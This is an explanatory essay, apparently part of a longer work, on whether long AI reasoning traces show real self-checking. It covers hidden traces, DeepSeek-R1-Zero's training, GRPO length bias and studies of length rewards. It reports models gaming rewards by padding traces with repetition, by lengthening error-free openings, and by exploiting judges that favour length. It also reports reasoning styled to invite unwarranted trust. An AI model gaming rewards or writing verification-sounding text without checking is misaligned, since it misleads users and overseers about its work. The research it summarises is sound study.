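# Does longer reasoning show that an AI model checked its answer?

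## Reasoning traces, self-checking and what would count as a check

A large language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Each prediction uses everything written so far, so a model that writes down an intermediate result can use it later, much as a person uses scratch paper.

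According to *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, researchers found in 2022 that models made fewer mistakes on simple logic and maths problems when the prompt contained worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. Since 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers have trained models to think step by step without the instruction. These are called reasoning models, and the text they write before an answer is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Parts of a trace often read like a person going over their own work ("Wait, let me double-check"), so a long trace can look like a sign that the model checked its answer.

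The training relies on questions whose answers a computer can mark. A maths problem has a known result; a program passes its tests or fails them. The model writes several attempts at a question, software marks the final answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that text like that of the successful attempts becomes more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, with the mark as the reward. In its simplest version the mark depends only on the final answer. Nobody marks the sentence "let me double-check" for whether any checking followed. Training could therefore make such sentences more common because they catch errors, or because they happen to turn up in attempts that succeed anyway. (DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in this way, produced a much-quoted "aha moment" of this sort.)

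Researchers broadly agree that reasoning models get more answers right, but they disagree about what the reasoning text shows. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that the method works, but that the text is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model and much of it is not useful. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University goes further and compares traces to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the exact words barely matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that the model reasons as a human would. If Bubeck is right, a passage that reads as a check probably is one, whereas on Kambhampati's view the wording is poor evidence of whether the model checked its answer.

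### What users see

Most users of the leading models never see a reasoning trace. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning tokens of its models, including the current GPT-6.2 Astra. It bills for them, reports their exact number with each response, and returns a summary of the reasoning to programmers who ask for one. In the sample usage record in *Reasoning models*, an earlier version of OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, which left 162 for the visible answer.

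Anthropic's approach is similar but somewhat more closed. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes a summary, which the newer Claude models omit unless the programmer requests it. Anthropic charges for the full trace, so the number of tokens billed does not match the number shown. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini returns only the final output by default. Summaries are optional and can come back empty, but the usage record still counts the hidden tokens (297 in one example, against 171 tokens of output). Of these four companies, only DeepSeek returns the raw chain of thought, which appears in a separate field alongside the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode*.

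Programmers use these interfaces. Someone using a chat application may see only how long the model spent reasoning, which is an even rougher measure because it also depends on server speed.

A second model writes the summary of a reasoning trace. When the summary contains the words "verified the result", the original passage may have been a careful recalculation or a single reassuring sentence, and the reader cannot inspect it to find out. The raw text tends to stay hidden even in cases of great public interest. After an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, the company released a rewritten summary of the chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine, two human experts produced this summary with the help of another OpenAI model, although Bubeck said that the company had released the chain of thought itself.

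The programmer partly controls how many tokens a model uses. OpenAI offers effort levels that range from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and within a given level its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Anthropic and Google have comparable controls, and Google specifies that its levels apply to the raw thoughts, not the summaries. A long trace may therefore reflect a hard question or the programmer's choice of setting.

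The developers describe their models as checking their work. Anthropic writes that Claude, when thinking is on, "checks intermediate results, and abandons paths that do not hold up". This describes what the traces contain, and perhaps what they achieve, but the statement includes no figure for how often the checks catch an error.

### Why length persuades

People seem to trust an answer more when it comes with more text. The best-known evidence is *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). In the relevant experiment, 179 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, with explanations of varying length, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while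 the shortest used about nine words to state the answer and how sure the model was.

Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, with a Bayes factor of 25 (the data were 25 times as probable if length mattered as if it did not). They were also more confident with short explanations than with the bare statement, with a Bayes factor of over 100. Long explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. The models' own internal probabilities, which participants could not see, scored around 0.75 to 0.78.

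This is not quite evidence about reasoning traces, because the models were older and each wrote its explanation on request after its answer was fixed, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer. Applying the result to a trace of 10,000 tokens, or to a line in an app that gives only the time taken, is an extrapolation, though a plausible one because a reader of such a line has even less to go on.

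Reading the reasoning closely may not reveal a skipped check, because readers seem to be especially poor at noticing missing steps. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in chains of reasoning about moral scenarios and showed one chain to each of 800 participants. When the chain contradicted itself, 69% of readers flagged an error. Only 39% did when a critical step was missing, and 16% did when the chain had no error. A confident tone lowered the odds of flagging an error by roughly two fifths. The study did not vary the length of the reasoning.

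### Four claims in one

Someone who reasons "it thought for a long time, so it must have checked" is running together four claims:

- The model produced many tokens.
- Some of those tokens read as checking.
- The checking could have caught an error, had there been one.
- The answer is right.

A usage record shows only how many tokens the model used. Someone has to read the trace to find out whether any of it looks like checking, but can mark the answer right or wrong without reading the trace. It is harder to establish that the checking could have caught an error, because that depends on what the model would have written if its candidate answer had been different.

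In an example from Anthropic's guide, the sample reasoning uses three lines of Euclid's algorithm to find that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. Suppose the model then adds a check. It might write that it applied the algorithm carefully, that the remainders shrank at each step as they should, and that the last nonzero remainder was 21, so the answer is confirmed. Most of this is true, but a model that had mistakenly arrived at 7 could have written the same sentences with 7 in place of 21. The model might instead write that 1071 is 21 × 51, that 462 is 21 × 22, and that 51 and 22 have no common factor. This check is shorter, and it would have exposed an answer of 7 as wrong, because dividing by 7 gives 153 and 66, which are both divisible by 3.

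An apparent check is text that reads as verification, whatever its effect. The passage about careful application and the divisions are both apparent checks. A working check is one whose outcome would probably have been different if the answer had been wrong, and only the divisions meet that definition. Separate terms are useful because calling every "let me double-check" a check names the text after what one hopes it does. According to Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 about the same habit in naming parts of programs, and called such names "wishful mnemonics".

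Repeating the calculation falls in between. Running Euclid's algorithm again from scratch would catch a random slip. But the first run is still in the model's input, and if the model copies the faulty line into the second run, it will confirm the wrong answer. Repeating the arithmetic, even perfectly, also won't reveal that the model misread the question.

### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

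Two numbers make "probably have been different" exact. The detection rate, $d$, is the share of wrong answers that a check flags. The false-alarm rate, $f$, is the share of right answers that it flags. Both describe how a check performs over many questions, so neither can be measured from a single trace.

Take a model whose first answer is right 70% of the time, and a check that flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Next to it, put an empty check that passes everything. For 1,000 questions the results are:

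| | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Answers flagged | Passed answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working check | 665 | 60 | 275 | 92% |
| Empty check | 700 | 300 | 0 | 70% |

An answer that passes the working check deserves much more trust than the model's answers in general, while passing the empty check should not change how much we trust an answer. Both checks could produce texts of the same length, with the same number of "Wait"s.

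In general, if $p$ is the chance that the answer was right before the check,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

When $d$ equals $f$, the formula reduces to $p$. So a check that flags 30% of all answers at random is no more useful than one that flags nothing, even though it looks far more critical. A check's usefulness depends on the gap between the two rates. The readers in the study by Park and colleagues flagged 39.4% of chains with a missing step and 15.5% of clean ones. By the same formula, if 70% of chains were clean to begin with, a chain that such a reader passed would be clean about 76% of the time, which is a small improvement.

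A model that catches an error still has to fix it. In the example, the model flagged 275 answers, 35 of which were right. If it redoes them and gets half right, its overall accuracy rises from 70% to about 80%. If the new answers are right only as often as the ones they replace, accuracy stays at 70%, and the check helps only if the model tells the user which answers it flagged.

### A passed check changes nothing

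In the example, the working check leaves 725 of 1,000 answers unchanged, as it should, since most of them were right. Those 725 traces each show a candidate answer, some text that reads as checking, and then the same answer again. An empty check looks the same, so an unchanged answer does not by itself show that a check was fake.

A single unchanged answer is weak evidence that a check is empty, but the evidence adds up. If the questions are independent, a working check has about a 4% chance of passing ten answers in a row, whereas an empty check always does. Ten unchanged answers in a row would therefore be a reason for suspicion. But this depends heavily on how good the model is. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the same working check passes 91% of answers, and passes ten in a row 40% of the time. The better the model, or the easier the questions, the more its checks will look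 empty even when they work. So a finding that most reflection confirms the first answer is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those first answers were wrong.

Wrong candidate answers are far more informative. The working check passes a wrong answer one time in five, so it would pass three in a row less than 1% of the time. A few known errors can distinguish the two checks even when dozens of easy successes can't. Researchers therefore have reason to plant errors, or to select cases where the first answer was wrong, rather than only counting how often models change their answers.

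### Tools for looking at a trace

Forced answering means cutting a reasoning trace short and making the model answer at once. If the forced answer halfway through matches the final one, the second half did not change the answer, but it may still have contained a working check that the answer passed.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes each token. For instance, a probe might use the activations at a candidate answer to predict whether that answer is right. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

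Researchers often report a probe's performance as an AUROC, which here is the chance that the probe ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. A check that only passes or flags answers also has an AUROC. If ties count as half, it equals $(1 + d - f)/2$, which is 0.875 for the working check in the example and 0.5 for the empty one.

Forced answering requires a reasoning trace that researchers can cut and resume, and probes require access to the network's internals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give the public neither for their leading models, so outside researchers mostly work with open models, which are often smaller. The researchers interviewed by Quanta Magazine all accepted that negative results from such models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones, and Bubeck said that one well-known set of failures no longer applies from GPT-5.5 onwards. This is a fair objection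 to generalising from old results, but it does not establish a detection rate for the new models.

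## How training made DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning longer, and what happens when length is rewarded

Much of the belief that long reasoning goes with self-checking comes from the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model. DeepSeek described it in a January 2025 paper, along with DeepSeek-R1, the product that followed from it. *Nature* published the work that September.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025, *DeepSeek-R1*) trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to continue text from web pages and e-books. They skipped the usual next stage, in which a model imitates written solutions, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Software gave two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. Neither reward depended on the content or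 length of the reasoning. The team didn't use AI models as graders because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, attempting 32 questions 16 times each at every step. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, another set of competition problems, its accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

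The responses also became much longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran the base model and R1-Zero on 500 MATH problems and counted the characters in their responses. Correct responses averaged 621 characters before training and 4,965 after it. Incorrect ones went from 1,039 to 8,206, so both grew about eightfold. Nearly all of R1-Zero's text is reasoning trace, since it writes little after the trace except the answer.

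### The "aha moment"

The best-known passage in the paper comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, where $a>1$. The model squares twice and correctly reaches $x^4-2ax^2-x+(a^2-a)=0$. After a gap in the printed text, it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then proposes to re-evaluate everything step by step, and the excerpt ends after it returns to the original equation and squares both sides again.

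The model appears to be checking its work here. The algebra printed before the interruption contains no error, and the printed part of the new attempt repeats that algebra. The paper leaves out the rest, so a reader can't tell whether the new attempt caught anything.

Guo and colleagues also counted how often the model used ten words that three experts had chosen because they suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The team inferred from these counts and the accuracy curve that the model had taught itself to reflect and explore alternatives, and that this greatly improved its results. They described the growth in thinking time as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation".

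The accuracy gain is not in doubt, but the word counts are weaker evidence than they look. If they are counts per response, they rose five- to sevenfold, slightly less than the eightfold growth in text that Liu and colleagues measured. That comparison is rough because the questions were different, but the model may have used reflective words at about the same rate as before, in longer responses. "Wait" did become more common in its own right. But at step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and Guo and colleagues attribute a jump in both length and accuracy to that change. The growth was therefore not due only to the model, and the spikes in "wait" came at about the same time as the new limit.

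DeepSeek also shaped the wording of the reasoning in R1, the released model. It first fine-tuned R1 on several thousand examples, favoring first-person reasoning that included reflection and verification. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more the same way. The team did this to improve the user experience. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users" and write that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects heuristics that DeepSeek engineered. So when R1 writes "I should double-check this", its developers chose the tone, whether or not the passage helps the answer.

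### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

R1-Zero's self-reflection seems to predate its training. Liu and colleagues tested its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on the same 500 MATH problems, and the responses already included "Aha!", "wait" and suggestions to verify the problem conditions again. One response about Pascal's triangle included "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

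Keywords alone don't reliably identify such passages. Liu and colleagues left "wait" and "try again" off their keyword list because these produced too many false positives, and even the stricter list sometimes failed. One response contained "increase k and check again", which was an instruction in a search procedure. They therefore counted a response as reflective only when it contained a keyword and a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, also classified it as reflective.

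The phrases probably come from the training text. DeepSeek reports that V3-Base was trained on a significant amount of reasoning-like text, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, searched OpenWebMath, a large collection of mathematical web pages, for phrases typical of an "aha moment". They found many matches in forum threads, where several people try approaches, abandon them and correct each other. Someone who writes "wait, that's wrong" in such a thread has often noticed a mistake. A model that imitates the thread can learn to write the phrase, to notice mistakes, or to do both.

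Reinforcement learning could still have turned occasional reflection into a useful habit. To look for this in R1-Zero, Liu and colleagues took questions on which the model had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. I don't think this is strong evidence against checking, because that share would include any questions the model always got right, and a model may reflect more when an attempt is already going badly.

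### The GRPO objective

None of this explains why the responses grew so long. One candidate explanation lies in the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to one question against each other. Guo and colleagues write the quantity that training tries to increase as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(w_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

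$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over questions and sampled responses.
- $G$ is the number of responses to one question, which was 16 for R1-Zero. The sum runs over these responses, $o_1$ to $o_G$.
- $R_i$ is the reward for response $o_i$.
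- $A_i$ is the advantage: how far that reward lies above or below the group's average (mean), divided by the group's standard deviation (std).
- $w_i$ is the probability of $o_i$ under the current model, divided by its probability under the slightly older version that wrote it. It starts at 1 and rises as training makes the response more likely.
- The clip function holds $w_i$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Together with the minimum, it removes the incentive to move much further on the same response.
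- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and $\beta$ (0.001 for R1-Zero) sets how much that drift costs.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 8 of 16 responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is right, it has an advantage of about 3.9 and the others about −0.26. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, their rewards are identical, so the group contributes no signal about correctness.

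### How dividing by length can favour long wrong answers

Liu and colleagues analysed a version of GRPO that works token by token. With the drift penalty left out, it is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\right]$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $o_i$, $t$ is a position in it, and $w_{i,t}$ is the same probability ratio for the single token at that position. The important factor is $1/|o_i|$, which spreads a response's advantage evenly over its tokens.

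If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and is 1,000 tokens long, each token receives a penalty of 0.001. If it is 4,000 tokens long, the penalty is 0.00025 per token, a quarter as much. Training therefore discourages the text of short wrong answers more strongly than the text of long ones, so over many updates, the wrong answers that remain should tend to be long. The effect is reversed for right answers, because a right answer of 1,000 tokens gets four times as much encouragement per token as one of 4,000.

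*RL in Name Only?* (2025) makes the same argument and adds an experiment with a simpler fine-tuning method. Models that learned from both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than models that learned only from right ones, as the argument predicts.

To remove the bias, Liu and colleagues divided by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of each response's length. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. They called the result Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). They compared it with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, using MATH questions.

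Under both methods, responses at first grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward levelled off, GRPO's responses kept growing while Dr. GRPO's did not. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, and accuracy held up. So some of the growth under GRPO seems to have been a side effect of the formula, but not all of it, because responses also lengthened under the corrected version. (By November 2026 the correction was part of the standard toolbox: *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists it among the named repairs to GRPO.)

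The bias also appears in code for PPO, an older algorithm. PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but all five open-source implementations that Liu and colleagues inspected did. Several attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used such code, and the researchers took the growth in length as a sign of success.

It is not clear that this bias affected R1-Zero itself, though the argument is popular. The formula in Guo and colleagues' paper uses the probability of the whole response and contains no $1/|o_i|$. Since the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, that formula, read literally, gives every token the full advantage at the start of an update, however long the response. But Liu and colleagues trace the factor to the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, and Guo and colleagues cite that paper for their method, so their formula may be shorthand for one that includes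 the factor.

Liu and colleagues' character counts also don't establish whether the bias was the main cause. Wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as right ones before training and 1.65 times as long afterwards, whereas one might expect wrong answers to have grown more if the bias had been the main cause. This is only slight evidence against that explanation, because the two models failed on different questions and the averages leave out responses that ran into the length limit.

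The choice of algorithm may also affect response length. Guo and colleagues note that PPO usually applies its drift penalty at every token, which may implicitly discourage long responses. GRPO handles the penalty separately. Two teams using different algorithms could therefore see different growth in length, even if they used the same questions and rewards and their models checked answers equally well.

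### The argument that GRPO only amplifies what is already there

In *CLIFF*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that GRPO lengthens responses only when the right ones are already longer than the wrong ones. Their argument starts from the fact that a response ends when the model writes a special end marker, which it can do at any position. Training tends to lengthen responses when it makes an ordinary token more likely where the end marker was a realistic alternative, and shortens them when it makes the end marker more likely.

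A response of $|o_i|$ tokens contains $|o_i|-1$ ordinary tokens and one end marker. Han and colleagues add up the advantages of all the ordinary tokens in a group and subtract those of the end markers. The advantages of the $G$ responses sum to zero, so most terms cancel and the net pressure on length becomes

$$\Phi=\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i|o_i|=G\sigma\,(L_{\text{right}}-L_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $L_{\text{right}}$ and $L_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average lengths of its right and wrong responses. The pressure is positive exactly when the right responses are longer on average. On this account, a model can't raise its score by padding, and training only strengthens whatever link between length and correctness its own attempts already have.

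The two arguments assume different formulas. Liu and colleagues divide each response by its own length, while Han and colleagues divide the whole group by its total number of tokens, which gives every token in the group the same weight. This second variant is known from another method, DAPO. Han and colleagues' derivation therefore starts from a formula that doesn't have the effect Liu and colleagues describe.

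Suppose a group has two right responses of 1,000 tokens each, with advantages of 1, and two wrong ones of 500 and 8,000 tokens, with advantages of −1. With equal weight per token, the pressure on length is 2,000 − 8,500 = −6,500, so training favours shorter responses. With division by each response's own length, the sum becomes $-2\sum A_i/|o_i|$, which is positive when the average of 1/length is higher among the wrong responses. Here that average is 0.00106 for the wrong responses and 0.001 for the right ones, so training slightly favours longer responses, even though the right responses are much shorter on average. The penalty per token is 0.002 for the short wrong response but only 0.000125 for the long one.

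So the derivations don't contradict each other. Han and colleagues' conclusion holds for the formula they use, but not for GRPO in general. Liu and colleagues' main claim is about which wrong answers persist, which is narrower than saying that GRPO makes responses longer. Both arguments also simplify. Han and colleagues' sum counts every position in a response equally, although the end marker is a realistic option at only a few of them.

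Testing Han and colleagues' condition requires several attempts at the same question, because GRPO compares those attempts with one another. R1-Zero's wrong answers were longer on average, but the averages mix easy and hard questions, so they don't show whether training favored longer or shorter responses.

If the condition did hold for R1-Zero, its growth in length would suggest that longer attempts succeeded more often during training, which would be more encouraging than a quirk of the formula. But the model could have succeeded in those attempts by working through more cases, or just writing out more arithmetic, without checking anything.

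### Paying a model to write more

In R1-Zero's case length was at most a side effect of the reward. Other researchers have rewarded it on purpose, which gives a cleaner test of whether longer traces bring better answers. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tried a reward with two terms:

$$R_i=\frac{L_i}{L_{\max}}+C_i$$

$L_i$ is the length of the response, $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length, and $C_i$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A right answer always scores higher than a wrong one, because even a wrong answer of the maximum length scores only 0. The rule becomes a problem when every attempt in a group is wrong. The model would learn nothing from such a group under ordinary GRPO, but the length term gives the longest wrong attempt the highest score.

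They also tried three gentler methods. The first used only questions whose correct responses were longer on average than the wrong ones. The second selected pairs in which the longest correct response was longer than the shortest wrong one. The third ignored responses that the length limit had cut off, so the model wasn't penalized for running out of space.

All of these methods made responses longer, the direct length reward most of all, and all of them hurt accuracy. More responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and an unfinished response counts as a failure. Chen and colleagues conclude that length is "a consequence, not a cause" of better performance. Their experiment supports "not a cause" more directly than "a consequence", because it shows that rewarding length did not improve accuracy, at least with the models and limits they used. In another of their runs, without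 a length reward, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 2.1% to 37.1% on AIME 2024 while its responses grew from about 500 tokens, and the extra text may well have been useful.

One variant rewarded particular words instead of length. Its bonus rose with the number of times a response used "however", "but", "wait", "verify" or "alternatively", up to a maximum of 1 at 20 uses. Responses still became longer, but this was the only variant in which accuracy did not fall noticeably.

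I think this variant tells us the most about checking. The reward treated a "verify" that introduced a test the same as one that introduced nothing, so a model could collect the full bonus by writing "but" 20 times. The cap was meant to discourage responses made only of keywords, and it may have helped keep accuracy up. Still, such a model would have been rewarded for the words themselves, so a reader couldn't tell from them whether it had checked its answer.

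Encouraging reflective wording does not always make responses longer, either. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a prompt that told it to verify its steps and recommended phrases such as "Wait" and "double check". It was about as accurate as the same model trained with a plain prompt, but its responses were shorter.

### Repetition as a way to earn the reward

Yeo and colleagues found the same problem when they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B using PPO and a reward of 1 for a right answer. Both models had already been fine-tuned on long traces from a stronger model. Although the reward included no bonus for length, responses grew until they hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy then fell, at some points almost to zero.

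To control this, Yeo and colleagues designed a reward that varies with length along a cosine curve. Shorter right answers get a higher reward, while longer wrong answers are penalized less so that the model keeps trying when it has not yet found a solution. The design in effect deliberately creates the incentive that Liu and colleagues had described as a bias, but adds a separate penalty for responses that reach the length limit.

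At first, the reward stabilized length and training accuracy, and Llama-3.1-8B did better on the test sets. With more training, the model began lengthening its traces on hard questions by repeating itself. It also used "alternatively," less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer different approaches. Long wrong answers were penalized less than short ones, so when the model couldn't solve a problem, repetition was an easy way to reduce the penalty.

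To fix this, they penalized repeated sequences of words at the tokens where the repetition occurred. The traces became shorter and the test scores improved, which means some of the text the penalty removed had not contributed to accuracy.

Small changes to the cosine reward had large effects on trace length. When longer right answers earned more, traces became much longer. Lowering the reward for right answers relative to wrong ones also lengthened traces. Yeo and colleagues interpret this as learned risk aversion, meaning the model has to be more confident before answering is worthwhile. If they are right, some of the extra text might involve real checking, since finding errors would help the model avoid wrong answers. But a model that simply puts off answering could produce traces of the same length, and their repetition result shows that this happens in practice.

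### When another model does the marking

Software can check a numerical answer or run a program, but it can't grade an essay or most other open-ended answers. Developers often use a second model to grade these, and its scores become part of the reward. If the second model gives longer answers higher scores, the model being trained will probably learn to write them.

Guo and colleagues took precautions against this when they trained R1 to be helpful. They trained the judge on 66,000 pairs of answers, in which the preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths overall. The judge scored the helpfulness of only the final summary, not the reasoning. Even so, the reward could rise while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. They used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

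The Chinese company MiniMax reported a similar problem with its M1 model in 2025. The judge tended to rate longer outputs higher whether or not the reasoning was better, so the team monitored length during training and recalibrated the judge when responses got longer without a matching gain in success.

A judge that looks at the reasoning itself can create the same incentive in a less obvious way. In Han and colleagues' method, Cliff, a teacher model reads each wrong response and finds the first mistake. Tokens from that point on receive the usual penalty, while the correct opening gets milder treatment or even a positive reward. A setting called $\lambda$ controls how large that reward is: at 0 the correct opening gets no bonus, and at 1 its tokens earn as much as those of a right answer. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the strongest teacher, the averages over four sets of mathematics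 problems were:

| Training method | Accuracy | Response length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 61.7% | 1,279 |
| Cliff, $\lambda=0$ | 65.7% | 1,506 |
| Cliff, $\lambda=0.5$ | 64.7% | 1,481 |
| Cliff, $\lambda=1$ | 64.0% | 1,959 |

Without the bonus, switching from GRPO to Cliff added about 230 tokens and raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. Setting the bonus to its maximum added another 450 tokens but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Han and colleagues attribute the extra length to the fact that a model can get more reward by lengthening the correct part of its answer, before the step where it is likely to fail. They therefore count any response that exceeds the length limit as wrong from its first token, because otherwise a long, unfinished response with no mistakes yet would score well.

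### Better answers without longer traces

In several training runs, accuracy improved without responses becoming longer than they were at the start. In one, Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly from the base model, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 77.4% on MATH-500 (500 problems from the MATH set) and from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024. Response length fell and then recovered, but never exceeded its starting value. The words "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" did not become noticeably more common. Yeo and colleagues suspect that length recovered because the drift penalty pulled the model back towards the longer outputs of the base model.

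Liu and colleagues trained the same base model using Dr. GRPO and a limit of 3,000 tokens. The trained model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, and the average over five problem sets rose from 38.2% (with the base model's best prompt) to 51.4%. Chen and colleagues likewise found that after a model had learned from R1's long traces, further reinforcement learning kept improving its accuracy while the length of its responses fluctuated or even fell.

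These models had about 7 billion parameters, and Yeo and colleagues think that theirs may have been too small to develop the behaviour reported for R1-Zero. Short limits also leave little room for long traces. R1-Zero may have needed its length to reach 77.9%, and nobody in these studies trained a model of its size with length held fixed. The smaller runs show that reinforcement learning can improve answers greatly without producing longer traces or more reflective words. They don't show whether the models checked their work in some less visible way or simply made fewer mistakes.

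## Many attempts at the same question: are the longer ones more often right?

Hard questions take more steps and cause more mistakes, so a model's long traces would tend to be wrong even if writing more always helped. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's wrong answers were about 1.65 times as long as its right ones, but that doesn't by itself show that long reasoning makes a model worse. Comparing several attempts by one model at one question is a fairer test.

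Suppose a model makes four attempts at an easy question and four at a hard one, with these invented results:

| Question | Length (tokens) | Result | Length minus question average | Result minus question average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 1,000 | wrong (0) | −1,000 | −0.75 |
| Easy | 2,000 | right (1) | 0 | +0.25 |
| Easy | 2,000 | right (1) | 0 | +0.25 |
| Easy | 3,000 | right (1) | +1,000 | +0.25 |
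| Hard | 7,000 | wrong (0) | −1,000 | −0.25 |
| Hard | 8,000 | wrong (0) | 0 | −0.25 |
| Hard | 8,000 | wrong (0) | 0 | −0.25 |
| Hard | 9,000 | right (1) | +1,000 | +0.75 |

Over all eight attempts, the right ones average 4,000 tokens and the wrong ones 6,000. The correlation between length and correctness, on a scale from −1 to 1, is −0.32. Yet on each question the shortest attempt failed and the longest succeeded. Subtracting each question's averages removes the difference between the two questions, and the correlation between the last two columns is +0.82. (A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds nothing to this calculation, because its last column is zero throughout.)

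### Ten models, sixteen attempts each

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for ten models whose traces they could read. These included DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, three Qwen 3 models and OpenAI's two openly released gpt-oss models. Each model made 16 attempts at each of 300 competition maths problems, spread evenly over six difficulty levels, and 198 graduate-level science questions. That came to about 8,000 traces per model.

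In the real data, unlike in the invented table, the shorter attempts at a question were more often right for most of the models on both sets of questions. This pattern was clearest on the harder maths problems. On easier ones the results were mixed, and a few of the DeepSeek models sometimes did better with longer attempts.

Subtracting averages removes the influence of the question but not of other factors, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. For every model except Claude, the researchers generated the 16 attempts at four temperatures. A high temperature could make an attempt both longer and worse, so it may account for some of the correlation.

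### Review ratio

Feng and colleagues measured how much of each trace reads as checking, which length alone doesn't show. They cut each trace at phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me double-check", then used Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, to label each piece as progress or review. Progress adds information that later steps rely on, whereas review goes back over existing material by reading, checking, restating or deleting it. The review ratio is the share of the trace's characters that are in review pieces.

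The researchers also labelled 30 long traces by hand, and Maverick's labels matched theirs on about 90% of the text. The researchers labelled 64% of the text as review, a category that includes plain restatement as well as apparent checks.

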